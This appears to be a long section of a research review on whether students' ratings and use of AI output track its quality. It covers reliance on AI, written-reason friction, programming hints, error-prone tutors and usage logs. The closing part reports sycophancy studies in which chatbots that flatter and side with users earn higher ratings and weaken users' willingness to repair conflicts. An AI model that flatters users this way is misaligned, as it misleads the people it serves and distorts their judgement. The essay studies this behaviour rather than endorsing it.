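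Experiments that pay people for correct answers show that they rely on AI less when accuracy matters to them. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where participants were reminded of these payments before every question, the payments reduced how often those with access to AI asked for its advice, from 5.27 of the six questions to 4.53. Their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People without AI still did much better, with 27% correct. Either the money was too little to change people's aims, or most of their reliance had another cause.

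PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a larger change in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants rejected faulty AI advice 42% of the time, instead of 20%, when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Because participants got the bonus and the feedback together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the feedback mattered a good deal. With feedback, 21% of participants gave up a confident, correct answer when the chatbot that had always been wrong disagreed, compared with 67% for the one that had always been right.

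If students have aims other than understanding the task, their ratings of how well a prompt serves those aims should predict use well. Researchers could ask both "Will this help you understand the task?" and "Is this good enough to get the task done?" A student who answers no to the first question and yes to the second can use the prompt without contradicting their ratings. Researchers could also tell a random half of the class that a test without AI will follow. Fewer of those students should then use prompts they consider bad for understanding. But students who dislike effort might also work harder for a test, so the pair of ratings is the more specific check.

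### Intentions only partly control behaviour

Some students may have meant to write their own prompt but not done it. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, and have studied it mostly in health behaviours such as exercise and diet.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change people's intentions and then measure what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 of them. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, set the result beside later reviews by Rhodes and Dickau, who looked at exercise, and by McDermott and colleagues, who looked at exercise and healthy eating. They also include a review by Sheeran and colleagues of experiments that changed attitudes, which are people's overall evaluations of doing something. The effects are in standard deviations:

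| Review | Experiments or interventions | Change in intention or attitude | Change in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Webb and Sheeran, intentions** | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| **Rhodes and Dickau, intentions** | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **McDermott and colleagues, intentions** | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| **Sheeran and colleagues, attitudes** | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

In the largest review of intentions, behaviour changed a little more than half as much as intentions did. The change in behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people doing something from 50% to about 64%. Changing people's intentions therefore affects their behaviour, but people do not always do what they have decided to do.

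Ratings are closer to attitudes than to intentions, and attitudes predict behaviour less well. Conner and Norman give average correlations with later behaviour of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions, each across more than 400 studies. If about half of the French ratings were good, the correlation between rating and use was about 0.11, or roughly 0.2 after a standard adjustment for yes-or-no data. Given the small sample, the true value could easily be 0.30. The French gap might therefore be fairly ordinary, since people's opinions and actions are loosely connected elsewhere too, even though it looks shocking as a percentage.

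One objection to this explanation is that most of the intention–behavior gap comes from people who intend to act and then don't, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. People who do something they hadn't intended contribute much less. For exercise, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap at 48% and likewise attributes it to people who intended to exercise but didn't. Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, summarises an update that found a gap of 47.6%, with very few people exercising without intending to. The French students seem to have done the opposite, by using something they had rejected.

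The objection fails if the students intended to write their own prompt but took the easier option of using the suggested one. The longer wording of the poor rating supports this interpretation, because it included a promise to write one's own question.

But the French students would have failed to act on their intentions 75.9% of the time, within minutes. That is surprisingly high, since only about half of the people who intend to exercise fail, and they usually have days or weeks to get tired or busy. Forgetting can't account for much of this. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of participants forgot to do what they intended after only five seconds, rising to 24% when their attention was divided. More plausibly, students found composing a question too hard, had second thoughts, or never had much of an intention.

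If-then plans would be a good test of whether weak follow-through explains the gap between ratings and use, because they help people carry out an intention without giving them a new reason to have it. A student might decide in advance, "If I rate a prompt poor, I will write down what it leaves out and put that in my question." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 94 tests, found that such plans improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations. If weak follow-through is the cause, the plan should mainly change the behaviour of students who said they would write their own prompt, and do little for those who rated the prompt poor but always meant to use it.

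### Requiring a written reason

The experiment by Tao and colleagues gives more detail on what happens when students have to explain their decisions. Students spent 20 minutes writing short proposals for analysing educational data, and each then received eight suggestions generated by GPT-4.1. Four of the eight were flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. A check of 152 suggestions found that 147 were as intended.

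All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 64 of them, chosen at random, also had to give brief reasons.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accepted sound suggestions** | 81% | 86% |
| **Accepted flawed suggestions** | 65% | 41% |
| **Students who accepted all eight** | 31% | 16% |
| **Median time of students who accepted all** | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
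| **Median time of other students** | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who gave reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′), calculated from the average acceptance rates, was about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, though this could be chance, so the students weren't just rejecting more suggestions of both kinds.

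Students who accepted every suggestion without giving reasons typically spent less than seven seconds on each, barely enough time to read it. The group that gave reasons had fewer students who accepted everything, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). This difference was also not the main reason that group accepted fewer flawed suggestions. The averages imply that among students who rejected at least one suggestion, those who gave no reasons accepted about 49% of the flawed ones, while those who gave reasons accepted about 30%.

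A separate group could accept all eight suggestions with one click, and 32% of them did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight. This similarity counts against the idea that students accept everything mainly to save clicks. Avoiding the effort of evaluating the suggestions seems to matter more, and students can do that just as easily by clicking "accept" eight times.

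Many of the written reasons were shallow. Students most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some relied on a general rule, like the student who accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the benefits that the AI had claimed.

Even students who rejected a flawed suggestion often missed what was wrong with it. Twenty-four rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was accurate. A student who rejects false evidence because it contradicts their argument would presumably reject true evidence for the same reason. By contrast, most students who rejected the faulty interpretation of results had found the error in its logic.

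It isn't clear why writing a reason helped when so many of the reasons were poor. Students who had to write one spent more time on the task, and being asked for a reason may have made them suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone can't explain the result, because students still accepted the sound suggestions. So students weren't rejecting everything out of suspicion, but a student who suspects a trick may read everything more carefully and still accept what is sound. The researchers propose a fairer comparison in which the other group also has to write something, but without evaluating the suggestions.

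The experiment is better evidence of how closely students scrutinise suggestions than of whether they override their own judgement. Tao and colleagues recorded decisions without asking for separate ratings, so a student who accepted a flawed suggestion may well have thought it was good. Researchers could ask every student to rate each suggestion first, then require a random half to give a written reason for each decision. If giving reasons helps students act on their own judgement, that half would use fewer of the suggestions they had rated poorly than the other half. If it only makes students look harder, some would change their minds about the suggestions, and a second rating would show this.

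### Friction as a remedy

Designers use the term "friction" for a deliberate extra step that slows a decision, such as delaying a program's advice or making the user ask for it. Requiring a reason is also friction, and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that it works better than extra clicks.

A student's own explanation also seems to have a different effect from giving users more information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw explanations and a more detailed breakdown of an AI's advice followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. But they also rejected incorrect advice less often, 35.4% of the time compared with 43.8%. They were more likely to accept the advice, but no better at judging whether it was correct. The tasks and participants differed from those in Tao and colleagues' study, so the results aren't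 directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to assume that an AI's explanation can replace the student's own.

Adding friction only to make students follow their ratings could do harm. If the French students had been unable to use any prompt they rated poor, the gap between ratings and use would have disappeared, but their chance of a high-level answer on those tasks would have fallen from about 56% to 39%, based on the percentages in the paper. Asking students what information a prompt leaves out would make more sense. It might improve the rating and would give them material for a better question.

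Any such requirement takes time. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't accept everything took about two and a half times as long when they had to give reasons. Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, a much higher share than current models normally produce. With fewer flaws to catch, the same effort would prevent fewer mistakes, and students might soon start writing "worth adding" every time.

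Friction also can't give students knowledge they lack. Some students recognised the invented theory because they already knew the research on learning. Others could have studied it at length without noticing anything wrong, unless they thought to look it up. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring reasons could therefore widen the gap between well-prepared students and everyone else. They couldn't check this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured students' prior knowledge.

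## How far students' ratings track the quality of AI output

Getting students to follow their own ratings helps only if the ratings are accurate. In the French study, students' ratings barely distinguished good ChatGPT answers from bad ones (d′ = 0.07). Ratings from a university programming course were much more accurate.

### Student and expert ratings of programming hints

In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a hint button next to every question in an online master's course on data science. When a student clicked it, GPT-4 received the student's faulty program and wrote a short hint about one bug, without giving the answer. Of the 74 students, 34 used the button, and they marked 139 hints as helpful or unhelpful. After the course, two experienced Python teachers reviewed the same hints together.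 They rated a hint high-quality only if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and left the student some thinking to do.

| | Experts: high quality | Experts: low quality | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Students: helpful** | 68 | 11 | 79 |
| **Students: unhelpful** | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| **Total** | 105 | 34 | 139 |

Students and experts agreed on 91 of the 139 hints, or 65.5%. Simple agreement is a poor measure when most of the items are good. The experts approved of 105 hints, so a student who clicked "helpful" every time without reading would have agreed with them 75.5% of the time.

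Without knowing a student's rating, the chance that the experts approved of a hint is 76%. A rating of "helpful" raises that chance to 86% (68 of 79). A rating of "unhelpful" lowers it to 62% (37 of 60), so the experts were still more likely than not to approve of a hint that a student disliked.

Students called 65% of the high-quality hints helpful and 32% of the low-quality ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.84. A student with this d′ and no bias toward either answer would classify about 66% of an even mix of hints correctly. The margin of error on d′ would be about 0.5 if the 139 ratings were independent, but it is wider than that because they came from only 34 students. These students were very probably better than chance at telling good hints from bad ones, but it's hard to say by how much.

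Several ratings of the same hint would be much stronger evidence than one. If three students independently called a hint unhelpful, the chance that the experts approved of it would fall from 76% to about 30%. But GPT-4 wrote each of these hints for one student's program, so no other student was in a position to rate it. The same problem arises with any help that an AI tailors to one person.

The programming students may have done better than the French students because they were older, knew more, or were getting hints about a program they had written and could run. A 14-year-old reading ChatGPT's account of fossils had much less to check it against. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

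### What the experts' rubric left out

So far this treats the experts as right whenever they disagreed with a student, and they weren't always. Phung and colleagues looked at the 37 hints that the experts liked and the students didn't, and found a likely reason for 26 of them:

- In ten cases, the student seemed to want more detail than the experts thought a hint should give.
- In eight, the hint didn't address the student's main concern.
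- In four, it added nothing to the hints the student had already received.
- In two, it dealt with a small bug when the student had no workable approach at all.
- In two, it told a student who was on the right track only that the code was incomplete.

One student had to load every Excel file in a folder and combine them, but had written a program that loaded a single file. GPT-4's hint asked whether the file path was correct. The experts approved the hint, which was reasonable but didn't address what the student was stuck on. The student had noted beforehand that the difficulty was how to merge the sheets, but the system didn't pass such notes on to GPT-4.

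Phung and colleagues added four criteria that were missing from the experts' rubric. A good hint now also had to address the student's concern, offer something earlier hints had not, deal with the most important bug and suit the student's progress. With the longer rubric, the experts rated all 16 hints in the last four groups as low-quality, as the students already had.

If those 16 verdicts changed and nothing else did, agreement would rise to 77% and d′ to about 1.5. These figures are far too generous to the students, because Phung and colleagues wrote the new criteria to fit these complaints. They acknowledge that they still need to examine how the longer rubric affects hints on which students and experts had agreed. If about 15 of the 68 hints that both had liked also failed the longer rubric, d′ would fall back to roughly 0.8.

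No rubric can settle the ten disagreements about detail. The experts thought students should work out the fix themselves, and the students presumably wanted to get on with the assignment. Who was right depends on what the students could do afterwards, which neither set of ratings measures.

The 11 hints that students liked and experts rejected are more worrying. Most were partly incorrect. Phung and colleagues suggest that students may have used the correct parts to fix their programs, but students may also have missed the errors.

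### Length, tone and clarity

Ratings may also respond to how much an AI writes. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a five-week study of 17 undergraduate teams whose weekly problem-solving chats included an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. In nine teams, the AI challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. In the other eight, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged neglected contributions, but it was instructed not to propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

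Students rated the teammate as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course didn't predict their ratings, so they were reacting to something that happened in the sessions. They may have mistaken length for help, or the teammate may have written more when it had more to contribute, since the system made it write when particular things happened, such as a member falling silent. To separate these explanations, a study would need to vary the length of the messages while keeping the content the same.

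Students also rated the supportive version as less helpful than the challenging one in every session. The average difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, though with so few teams it could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.7. Anyone choosing on helpfulness ratings alone would have dropped the supportive version, yet the teams that used it began with lower ratings of their own collaboration and ended with higher ones.

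That might have been the right decision anyway. The collaboration scores are also students' opinions, from just three survey questions. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the scores improved because the teams bonded over putting up with an unhelpful teammate, and the teams that rated it least helpful did improve the most.

People may also reward an AI for agreeing with them, but there is very little classroom evidence about this. Some of Nixon's students called the supportive teammate a "yes-man" and an "annoying cheerleader", so constant encouragement didn't win them over. However, students can notice empty praise in a group chat much more easily than they can notice that an AI has accepted their own mistake.

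The evidence on clarity is a bit better. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61% of students preferred feedback from a smaller language model, 24% preferred a human's and 15% preferred a large language model's. Students rated the smaller model's feedback significantly higher for overall quality and praised its clarity and structure, but the differences in detail, specificity and helpfulness were not statistically significant. Students are right to value clarity, since feedback that nobody can follow is useless, but they could easily rate a clear comment on a trivial problem above a muddled comment on a serious one.

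*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) found that teaching assistants with AI help gave longer feedback, and gave it more often. Students rated it as no less useful, and experts saw no drop in quality. This is only weak evidence that students' ratings track quality, because it is easy for two groups to agree that there is no difference. The ratings also cover only the feedback that students received and chose to evaluate.

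### A cybersecurity tutor with poor ratings

Low ratings can also be accurate. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) followed 309 students who used an AI tutor during a semester-long cybersecurity course. The students solved practical challenges, such as attacking a deliberately vulnerable web server, and proved success by finding a hidden string of text. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was instructed to guide students by asking questions.

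Of the 293 students in the final survey, 55.6% agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts and 49.1% that it helped them find bugs. Although 64.8% found its responses easy to understand, only 40.6% felt able to trust its information, so some students evidently didn't assume that a readable answer was reliable.

More than half of the students (57.3%) stopped using the tutor or cut down during the semester, most commonly because it was bad at the harder challenges. Tompkins and colleagues checked whether students were just using it badly. They divided the longer conversations into proactive ones, in which students asked focused questions about their own attempts, and reactive ones, in which students mostly pasted in code and errors for the tutor to diagnose. If poor technique explained the poor ratings, students with a larger share of proactive conversations should have liked the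 tutor more. These students found it no more useful, and they trusted it less (a correlation of −0.23).

Tompkins and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect the tutor's real limitations, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Completion rates fell from 99% in the first module to 80.4% in the last. This fits the students' complaints, but it would probably happen with any tutor as the challenges got harder. Students who ask focused questions may also be stronger students with higher expectations.

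The conversation logs more directly support students' complaint that the tutor repeated itself and went in circles. The reactive conversations did tend to settle into loops of pasting and checking. This was partly the fault of students who kept sending the same kind of message, but they were right that the conversations weren't making progress.

### Physics dialogues with high ratings and frequent errors

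Students can also be right to give high ratings. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested university students on basic mechanics and then had them talk to GPT-4o for up to 40 minutes. A randomly chosen half discussed the questions they had got wrong, while the others discussed the history of physics. The researchers warned everyone that the AI could get up to 40% of the questions wrong.

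Both groups scored about 51% on the first test. On a second test straight after the conversations, the students who had discussed their mistakes scored 73.2% and the others 62.7%. The students who had discussed their mistakes rated 91% of their 822 dialogues as fairly or very helpful.

On average, then, the students were right that the dialogues helped. But their ratings are of little use for finding the better dialogues, because they rated nearly all of them helpful. Six physics graduate students divided the dialogues among themselves and found a definite error in nearly 20% of them. The original students rated all but 75 dialogues helpful, so they must have given that rating to at least half of those with a definite error.

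Those errors did surprisingly little harm. Each question on the first test was paired with one on the second, and students did about equally well on the second question whether the AI had explained the key concept clearly, wrongly or not at all. Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking the problem through mattered more than the explanation. If so, students who rated a faulty dialogue as helpful may have been right that they learned something from it, even if they were wrong about the physics.

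Another possible explanation is that the researchers had given the AI the correct answer to every question under discussion, so even a dialogue with bad physics would usually have led the student to the right conclusion. Students learning from an ordinary chatbot don't have this protection. The comparison also isn't randomised, and the AI may have explained the easier concepts better.

### Errors outside the student's knowledge

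An AI that gets a crucial fact wrong can do a lot of harm. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study in which Tiffany Li and collaborators programmed a chatbot to make specific mistakes about introductory statistics. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could check the chatbot against an online textbook and a search engine, and earn a small bonus by reporting problems with a button under each response.

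*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* describes a quasi-experiment in which participants whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one. When they encountered an error, their accuracy on the practice problems was 25% to 30%, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made no errors. Because this was a quasi-experiment, the groups may have differed to begin with, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

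Failing to report an error isn't the same as rating the answer highly, and a few participants may have noticed a problem without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that most didn't notice. Some checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already knew. This is a sensible way for experts to save time, but it works very badly for beginners. In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also blame excessive trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

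Some errors are much easier to spot than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives examples from AI feedback on statistics exams. In one, the question was about a table of dog and cat owners, but the AI's feedback mentioned birds and fishes. Any student can see that mistake. In others, the AI treated an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (small, medium, large), as if it were nominal, with no order. A student who hasn't yet grasped the difference can't catch this. The researchers relied on their own reasoning to divide errors into easy and hard ones and didn't test what students notice, but the division fits Li's results well.

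Students seem to rate accuracy better when they already know the subject. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback or maths feedback with errors none, half or all of the time. Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those who knew more maths were better at recognising faulty feedback. This is a fairly easy test, because an AI that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong. The study's usefulness ratings are best ignored because its summary contains contradictory claims, that learners found the always-wrong feedback the most useful and that usefulness declined as errors increased.

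Students can also learn to be warier of AI output. In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, 18 of 21 upper secondary students described realising that AI could sound convincing and still be wrong, usually after a bad experience with it. One had thought of it as a teacher that never made mistakes, and discovered that it had given a wrong answer to a physics problem only when the homework got a bad grade.

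### What students believe they have learned

Judging how much one has learned is a separate skill from judging an answer. Contractor and Reyes asked their students, after the test a week later, how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. They also asked the same about other students. The differences show what students thought access to AI did to scores, in percentage points:

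| | Effect on own score | Effect on other students' scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Belief of students with AI access** | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| **Belief of students without AI access** | +25.5 | +14.2 |
| **Measured effect of access** | +3.9 | +3.9 |

Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on themselves about correctly, while students without access overestimated the effect more than sixfold. The measured effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 8.1 points, and the estimate in the July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes is 5.1. The students without access were far too optimistic on any of these figures.

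General experience of AI can't explain the difference, because more than 80% of students at the college already used it. Having just used AI for this particular task seems to have given students a more realistic idea of what it had done for them. The experience didn't change their opinion of AI in general much, since they still thought AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points.

Individual students can also misjudge their own gains even when the average is accurate. Right after studying, the two groups rated their knowledge of the topic almost identically on a scale from 0 to 10, but the students with AI access scored 7.2 points higher on the test.

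Students with AI access also enjoyed the task slightly more, by 0.58 points out of 10, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Enjoyment may partly explain why 88% of AI users called the AI helpful, even though students with access estimated that it raised their own scores by only three points.

Using a tool doesn't always correct people's beliefs about it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed, after working with AI, that it had made them about 20% faster, although it had made them 19% slower.

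Students seem to realise that help with an assignment may not carry over to an exam. In a survey described in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7% said AI had improved their assignment grades and 61.4% said it had improved their exam grades. This difference is consistent with the lower exam scores in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. Those scores are also a reason to doubt that AI improved exam grades for as many as 61.4% of the students surveyed.

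Ratings can suggest a difference in learning where none exists. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), participants found AI feedback clearer, more satisfying and less mentally demanding than educators' feedback, but learned about the same amount from both. They may still have been right that the AI feedback was clearer.

Students' impressions were even less accurate in the best-known classroom result, where they felt that they had learned less in the classes where they had learned more. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures by experienced, highly rated physics instructors with active classes, in which students spent part of the time working in groups. The content and handouts were the same, but students learned more in the active classes and felt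 that they had learned less. According to meristem's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, a summary for university teachers, each student took part in both kinds of class, so the difference wasn't due to harsher raters ending up in the active ones.

The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* reports that students found the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. Deslauriers's explanation is that a brilliant lecture gives students a feeling of learning that doesn't last.

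None of this involved AI, but a chatbot's polished explanation partly resembles a polished lecture. Students' preference for a chatbot that explains everything over one that makes them work is therefore weak evidence about which teaches better. Nor does a chatbot's unpopularity show that it is good for students. Eastwood's students rated a Socratic chatbot lowest, possibly because it was a bad tutor.

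### The kinds of quality students can judge

Students are probably most reliable when judging whether help is relevant to their problem, because they know what they are stuck on and an expert reading their work afterwards may not. The evidence for this is the programming hints on which the experts changed their minds and the cybersecurity students' complaints about repetition. That evidence comes from adults on two technical courses, so the conclusion may not apply to younger students who can't yet say what is confusing them.

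Clarity is even easier for students to rate, because nobody knows better than the student whether an explanation was clear to them. They may still have misunderstood an explanation they found clear.

Students may also be better at comparing answers than at judging one alone. In *Feedback That Clicks* (2025), physics students ranked three pieces of AI feedback by usefulness. The first came from a prompt they had written themselves, the second from one that used basic prompt-writing techniques, and the third from one that added principles of effective feedback. Most students (61.2%) ranked the feedback from their own prompt last. But 30.2% ranked the feedback from the third prompt last, compared with 8.6% for the second, so students didn't simply prefer feedback from more elaborate prompts. The French students could hardly tell good prompts from bad before seeing any answers, so it may help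 to judge the results side by side.

People can recognize the better of two answers without being able to identify the errors in either. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about medication. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each preferred the doctors' answers in at least 97% of 70 cases. The reliability score for their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for preferences but 0.49 for which answers contained factual errors. The choice was easy because the doctors' answers were much better, and the beginner may not have been a student. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if spotting errors takes more knowledge than choosing the better answer.

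Students seem to judge accuracy better when they have something to check the answer against, but the check probably has to be one they come across without looking for it. A programmer can run the code, and a cybersecurity student can tell whether they have found the hidden text. Li's statistics learners had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most of the errors.

Missing depth is harder to notice than a mistake, because the student has to think of something that isn't there. In about 45% of the physics dialogues, the AI left out the key concept, only touched on it or got it wrong. Students rated so few dialogues as less than helpful that they must have approved of at least roughly four-fifths of the ones with this problem. They may have missed the problem, or noticed it and still found the conversation worthwhile.

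The evidence that students judge accurately is weakest for their own learning, where a test is a much safer guide. Contractor and Reyes's students were about right on average once they had tried AI on the task, but Deslauriers's students had attended both kinds of class and still thought they had learned more from the one that taught them less.

The usual question, "Was this helpful?", mixes several judgements. A programming student who clicks "unhelpful" might mean that the hint was wrong, that it concerned a different bug or that it didn't give the answer away. "Did this address the problem you were stuck on?" is a better question, because the student is most likely to know the answer.

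## What ratings and usage data can show when AI systems are evaluated or trained

Heavy use is a sign of good AI output only if users rate good output above bad and use what they rate highly. People with usage logs will be tempted to rely on them regardless, because logging what students use takes almost no effort, while marking output by hand is slow.

### From quality to use

Suppose users rate 65% of good output as good, but also 55% of bad output. They use 85% of what they rate good and 75% of what they rate poor. Suppose too that quality affects use only through the rating, so that users are equally likely to use a good and a bad suggestion if they gave both the same rating. They then use

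0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5% of the good output

0.55 × 85% + 0.45 × 75% = 80.5% of the bad output

which is a difference of one percentage point. A quicker way to get this figure is to multiply the difference in ratings by the difference a rating makes to use:

(0.65 − 0.55) × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.01

The result for the French prompts is even smaller. A student with a d′ of 0.19 and no leaning towards either rating would approve about 7.6 percentage points more of the efficient prompts than of the inefficient ones. Abdelghani and colleagues found a nine-point difference in use between well-rated and poorly rated prompts, and multiplying the two differences gives about 0.7 points.

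Improving only one of the two numbers doesn't help much. The table combines the French figures with those of the master's students who rated programming hints and with the invented Class A, where use followed ratings closely. All figures are in percentage points:

| Case | Good output rated good more often by | Output rated good used more often by | Good output used more often by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
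| **Invented example** | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| **French prompts** | 7.6 | 9 | 0.7 |
| **Programming students' ratings, French students' use** | 32 | 9 | 2.9 |
| **Programming students' ratings, Class A's use** | 32 | 60 | 19 |

Heavy use therefore doesn't show that poorly rated output is good. In the invented example, people use about 81% of all suggestions. If half of them are good, learning that someone used a suggestion raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 50.3%. Learning that they rated it good raises the chance to 54%, which is still a small increase, but a much larger one.

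The assumption that quality affects use only through the rating can be wrong, because users may notice things while using the output that they missed when they rated it. A programmer might approve of some code, then delete it when it crashes. Suppose that, among suggestions with the same rating, users keep good ones five percentage points more often than bad ones. The total difference in use is then about six points instead of one, and the log contains information about quality that the ratings lack. A researcher with an independent measure of quality can check for this by comparing how often users keep good and bad output that they rated the same.

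If use means sending a prompt, it can't reflect the answer's quality, because students send the prompt before they see the answer. Even so, the untrained students in the second French study accepted efficient prompts 12.5 points more often than inefficient ones. They may have noticed faults that they wouldn't have mentioned in a rating, or they may just have judged the prompts a little better than the first group did and acted on their opinions more consistently.

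Bad output can also increase use, as it probably did for the Socratic chatbot that couldn't see students' code.

### Preference and performance

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared users' preferences with how fast they worked. They gave 243 people, 80% of them computer-science students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some had no AI, some had autocomplete that suggested code as they typed, and others had a chatbot. The models are now very old, but few studies have recorded ratings, use and performance together.

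| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CodeLlama-7b** | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| **CodeLlama-34b** | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| **GPT-3.5** | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Compared with that, CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved users time and the smaller CodeLlama-7b didn't. Yet users accepted and copied less of the larger model's code and rated it less helpful.

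Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. This is a bit too strong, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, and the differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that users' behaviour didn't reveal a real difference between those two models. People using the larger one as a chatbot finished tasks 22.8% faster than those using the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but copied from its answers about equally often.

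Users disliked CodeLlama-34b for understandable reasons. Its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code, and its chatbot took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. People still finished sooner with it despite these problems.

Ratings and use put the three models in the same order in this study. A small gap between ratings and use therefore does not guarantee that either measures performance.

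A different usage measure, whether programmers keep the code they accept, did better. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was kept more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the completion times. This may be partly because people accepted so few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions that they accepted only the obviously good ones. But keeping code is plausibly a better sign of its quality than accepting it, because by then the programmer has had time to read or run it.

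*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people preferred the kind of explanation that made them worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Participants judged from photographs whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was wrong a quarter of the time, and explained it either by showing photographs of similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

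Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates. When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation worked about equally well.

This preference lowered their overall accuracy only slightly. With an AI that was right three-quarters of the time, the reported figures imply about 73% correct answers with the lists and 74% with the similar plates. The difference would be larger with a less accurate AI.

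People's preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's decisions instead of making their own, and 62% preferred the similar plates. A student might likewise rate one explanation higher after reading carefully for a research study but prefer another when doing homework.

### Ratings of flattering answers

More recent research on whether ratings can mislead has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

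Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers about 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. After chats about real conflicts, those the chatbot had endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed that the chatbot was taking their side.

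Ratings and intended use agreed here too, so a developer who looked at both would have been more confident in the chatbot that gave people a more flattering picture of themselves. But participants only said they would return, and the study didn't check whether they did. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of being told they were wrong.

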